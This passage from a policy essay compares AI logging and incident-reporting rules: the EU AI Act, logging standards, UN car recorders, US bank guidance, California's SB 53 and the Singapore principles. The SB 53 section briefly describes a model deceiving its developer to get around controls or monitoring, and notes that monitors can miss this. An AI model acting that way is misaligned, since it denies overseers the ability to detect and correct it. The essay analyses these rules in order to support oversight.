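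Article 73 may nevertheless bind few providers for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the part of the Act that the EU postponed, so a provider could argue that no system legally has that status yet. Read literally, the exemption for systems placed on the market before December 2027 also removes their operators from the scope of almost the whole Act, including Article 73, and every system on the market today falls before that cutoff.

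A regulator could reply that Parliament and the Council deliberately left Article 73 unchanged and said they did not intend to reduce protection. Mahale treats the duty to investigate incidents as already in force, which is the natural reading of the dates, but a court may have to decide whom the duty covers. Until then, a provider would be wise to report, since an unnecessary report does much less harm than concealing a death.

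### A right to an explanation without a record

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a stand-alone high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful. For example, if a bank uses an AI agent to assess a loan application in December 2026 and then rejects it, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision.

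Mahale points out that this right took effect on 2 August 2026, 16 months before the logging duty for the same systems. During those 16 months, the bank may have to explain a decision even though the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to record how the agent reached it. The EU also postponed the authorities' power under the Act to demand the logs. The doubts about Article 73 apply here too, so the bank might dispute that it owes an explanation.

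Other laws fill part of the gap. Banks already keep records under financial regulation, although those rules weren't designed for tracing an AI agent's steps. EU data protection law also contains a similar right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer after an automated credit check, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. This right covers automated decisions, so it may not help if a bank employee made the real choice.

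Even a full log might not greatly improve the explanation under Article 86. The bank has to explain what part the system played, but not which tool call or piece of data produced its output. The bank could truthfully say that the agent recommended rejection because of high debt and that an employee agreed. If the agent had read another customer's debts, the applicant would need the log to find out.

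The hospital's patients probably have no right under Article 86, because it doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

### Two unfinished logging standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to the European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

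*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the international standard as drafted in December 2025. Three kinds of activity trigger a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring such as a safety check, and human oversight such as an operator's intervention. Entries about errors include the error's code, severity and impact, what the system was doing, and the response, including retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. Other details include the time, the component and, where privacy allows, the user.

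The organisation's own rules determine who may read, write or delete logs. The organisation may share logs with a third party only if that party has permission, can keep them secure and will delete them when it no longer needs them. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed format, so logs from the hospital's agent and the pharmacy's system could be hard to combine even if both follow the standard.

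The European draft also sets requirements for choosing which events to log. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes events that help people analyse hazards, detect substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and supervise it in use. Providers must continually reassess which events they log. The draft relies on a separate standard for risk management, which is also unfinished.

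Neither standard is final. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international one had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* also lists it at that stage. The European draft was open for comment until 20 August and, according to its cover, may not yet be called a European Standard. Mahale found no harmonised standard under the AI Act in the Official Journal, so the presumption of compliance seems unavailable for now.

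Logs that follow these standards would record retries and human interventions as well as successful steps. But the provider still decides, through its own risk assessment, which events matter. When the hospital's agent read Monday's outdated blood test, the software worked normally and produced no error code. The log would show the problem only if the provider had foreseen outdated tests as a hazard and chosen to record test dates. Like fixed escalation rules, the risk assessment covers only hazards that someone foresaw.

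This flexibility makes sense because a hiring tool and a medical device need different fields, and a single list could force both to collect irrelevant personal data. The rules could still set a short common minimum, with each provider adding fields for its own risks.

### What a car must record

UN rules for automated driving show what minimum recording requirements could look like. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant driver supervision. Each car must have a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure.

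Each entry gives the event, the reason for it where relevant, the date and the time to the second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering, and the data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard UN impact tests.

The regulation can be this specific because regulators knew the recorder had to settle whether the person or the system was driving. It doesn't require a record of what the car perceived. After the Tempe crash, such a recorder could have shown that the system was active and when the operator took over, but not that the system kept changing its classification of the woman. The NTSB learned that from Uber's much more detailed data. Engineers need the developer's own logs like these to learn why a car failed to brake.

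### Bank models and the exclusion of AI agents

US banking regulators, by contrast, have moved towards fewer specific expectations. Since 2011, their main guidance on the risks of using models had been SR 11-7, which called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions. On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including one from 1997 on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

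The new guidance mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It retains the principle of "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough influence to secure changes critically examine a model. It also describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice, and advises banks to validate suppliers' products even when they can't see the code. But it covers documentation in only two sentences, which say that adequate records help. Supervisors won't criticize banks simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

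A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a traditional statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an AI agent that recommends which ones to reject. The regulators expect banks to choose controls for such agents through their existing risk management. This avoids setting rules too early, but it gives banks less specific guidance on these systems than on the traditional models they understand better.

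### California's reports on catastrophic risks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

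Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its parameters. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

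One patient harmed by an outdated blood test would probably not qualify as a reportable incident under California's SB 53, since nobody lost control of the model in the sense the law seems to intend. The EU's rules are better suited to ordinary harm, but SB 53 can reveal dangerous behaviour at a developer before the model has any customers. Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't specify what logs a developer must keep, and nobody can report deception that the developer's monitors missed.

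### Non-binding guidance from Singapore

In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including auditability, traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government institutes, contributed to the Consensus. It describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so a company can ignore it without penalty.

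Guidance like this can still influence buyers and future laws. The hospital could make the principles binding on itself and its supplier by writing them into their contract. The contract would need details such as the required fields and deadlines, because a promise of "auditability" alone would be hard to enforce. Bengio and colleagues warn that some principles are supported by much better evidence and tools than others.

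### Paperwork or evidence

Critics argue that such laws produce documents instead of safety. In explaining the postponement, the EU conceded that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, which gives the critics some support. New York City's hiring law requires audits to be published, yet it has led to few audits and little enforcement. A provider might satisfy the AI Act with six months of logs that omit the approval times an auditor needs.

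Defenders of record-keeping duties can reply that without them the evidence may never exist. An organisation that expects blame has a reason to record less, and nobody can recreate a missing approval time after an injury. Laws that give victims access to evidence don't solve this. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to someone with a plausible claim, but only evidence the manufacturer has. The injured person generally has three years to sue, and a provider that kept its logs for six months may have nothing to disclose by then.

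Bengio and colleagues similarly write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them.

The criticism applies best to long general descriptions of a system, which a provider can write without learning anything about how the system behaves. It is weaker against records made while the system acts, which are also cheap to store. If the hospital kept a megabyte for each of its 73,000 proposals a year, the annual total would be 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a better reason than cost to delete logs early, though the safeguards described earlier reduce the privacy risk.

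The EU could have postponed most of the documentation requirements but still required records to include a few basic fields from August 2026, such as the system version, the data used, each action, and the time and content of each approval. Providers would have had to guess at some details without a finished standard, but a bank asked this winter to explain a rejected loan would have had to keep a record of what its AI agent read.
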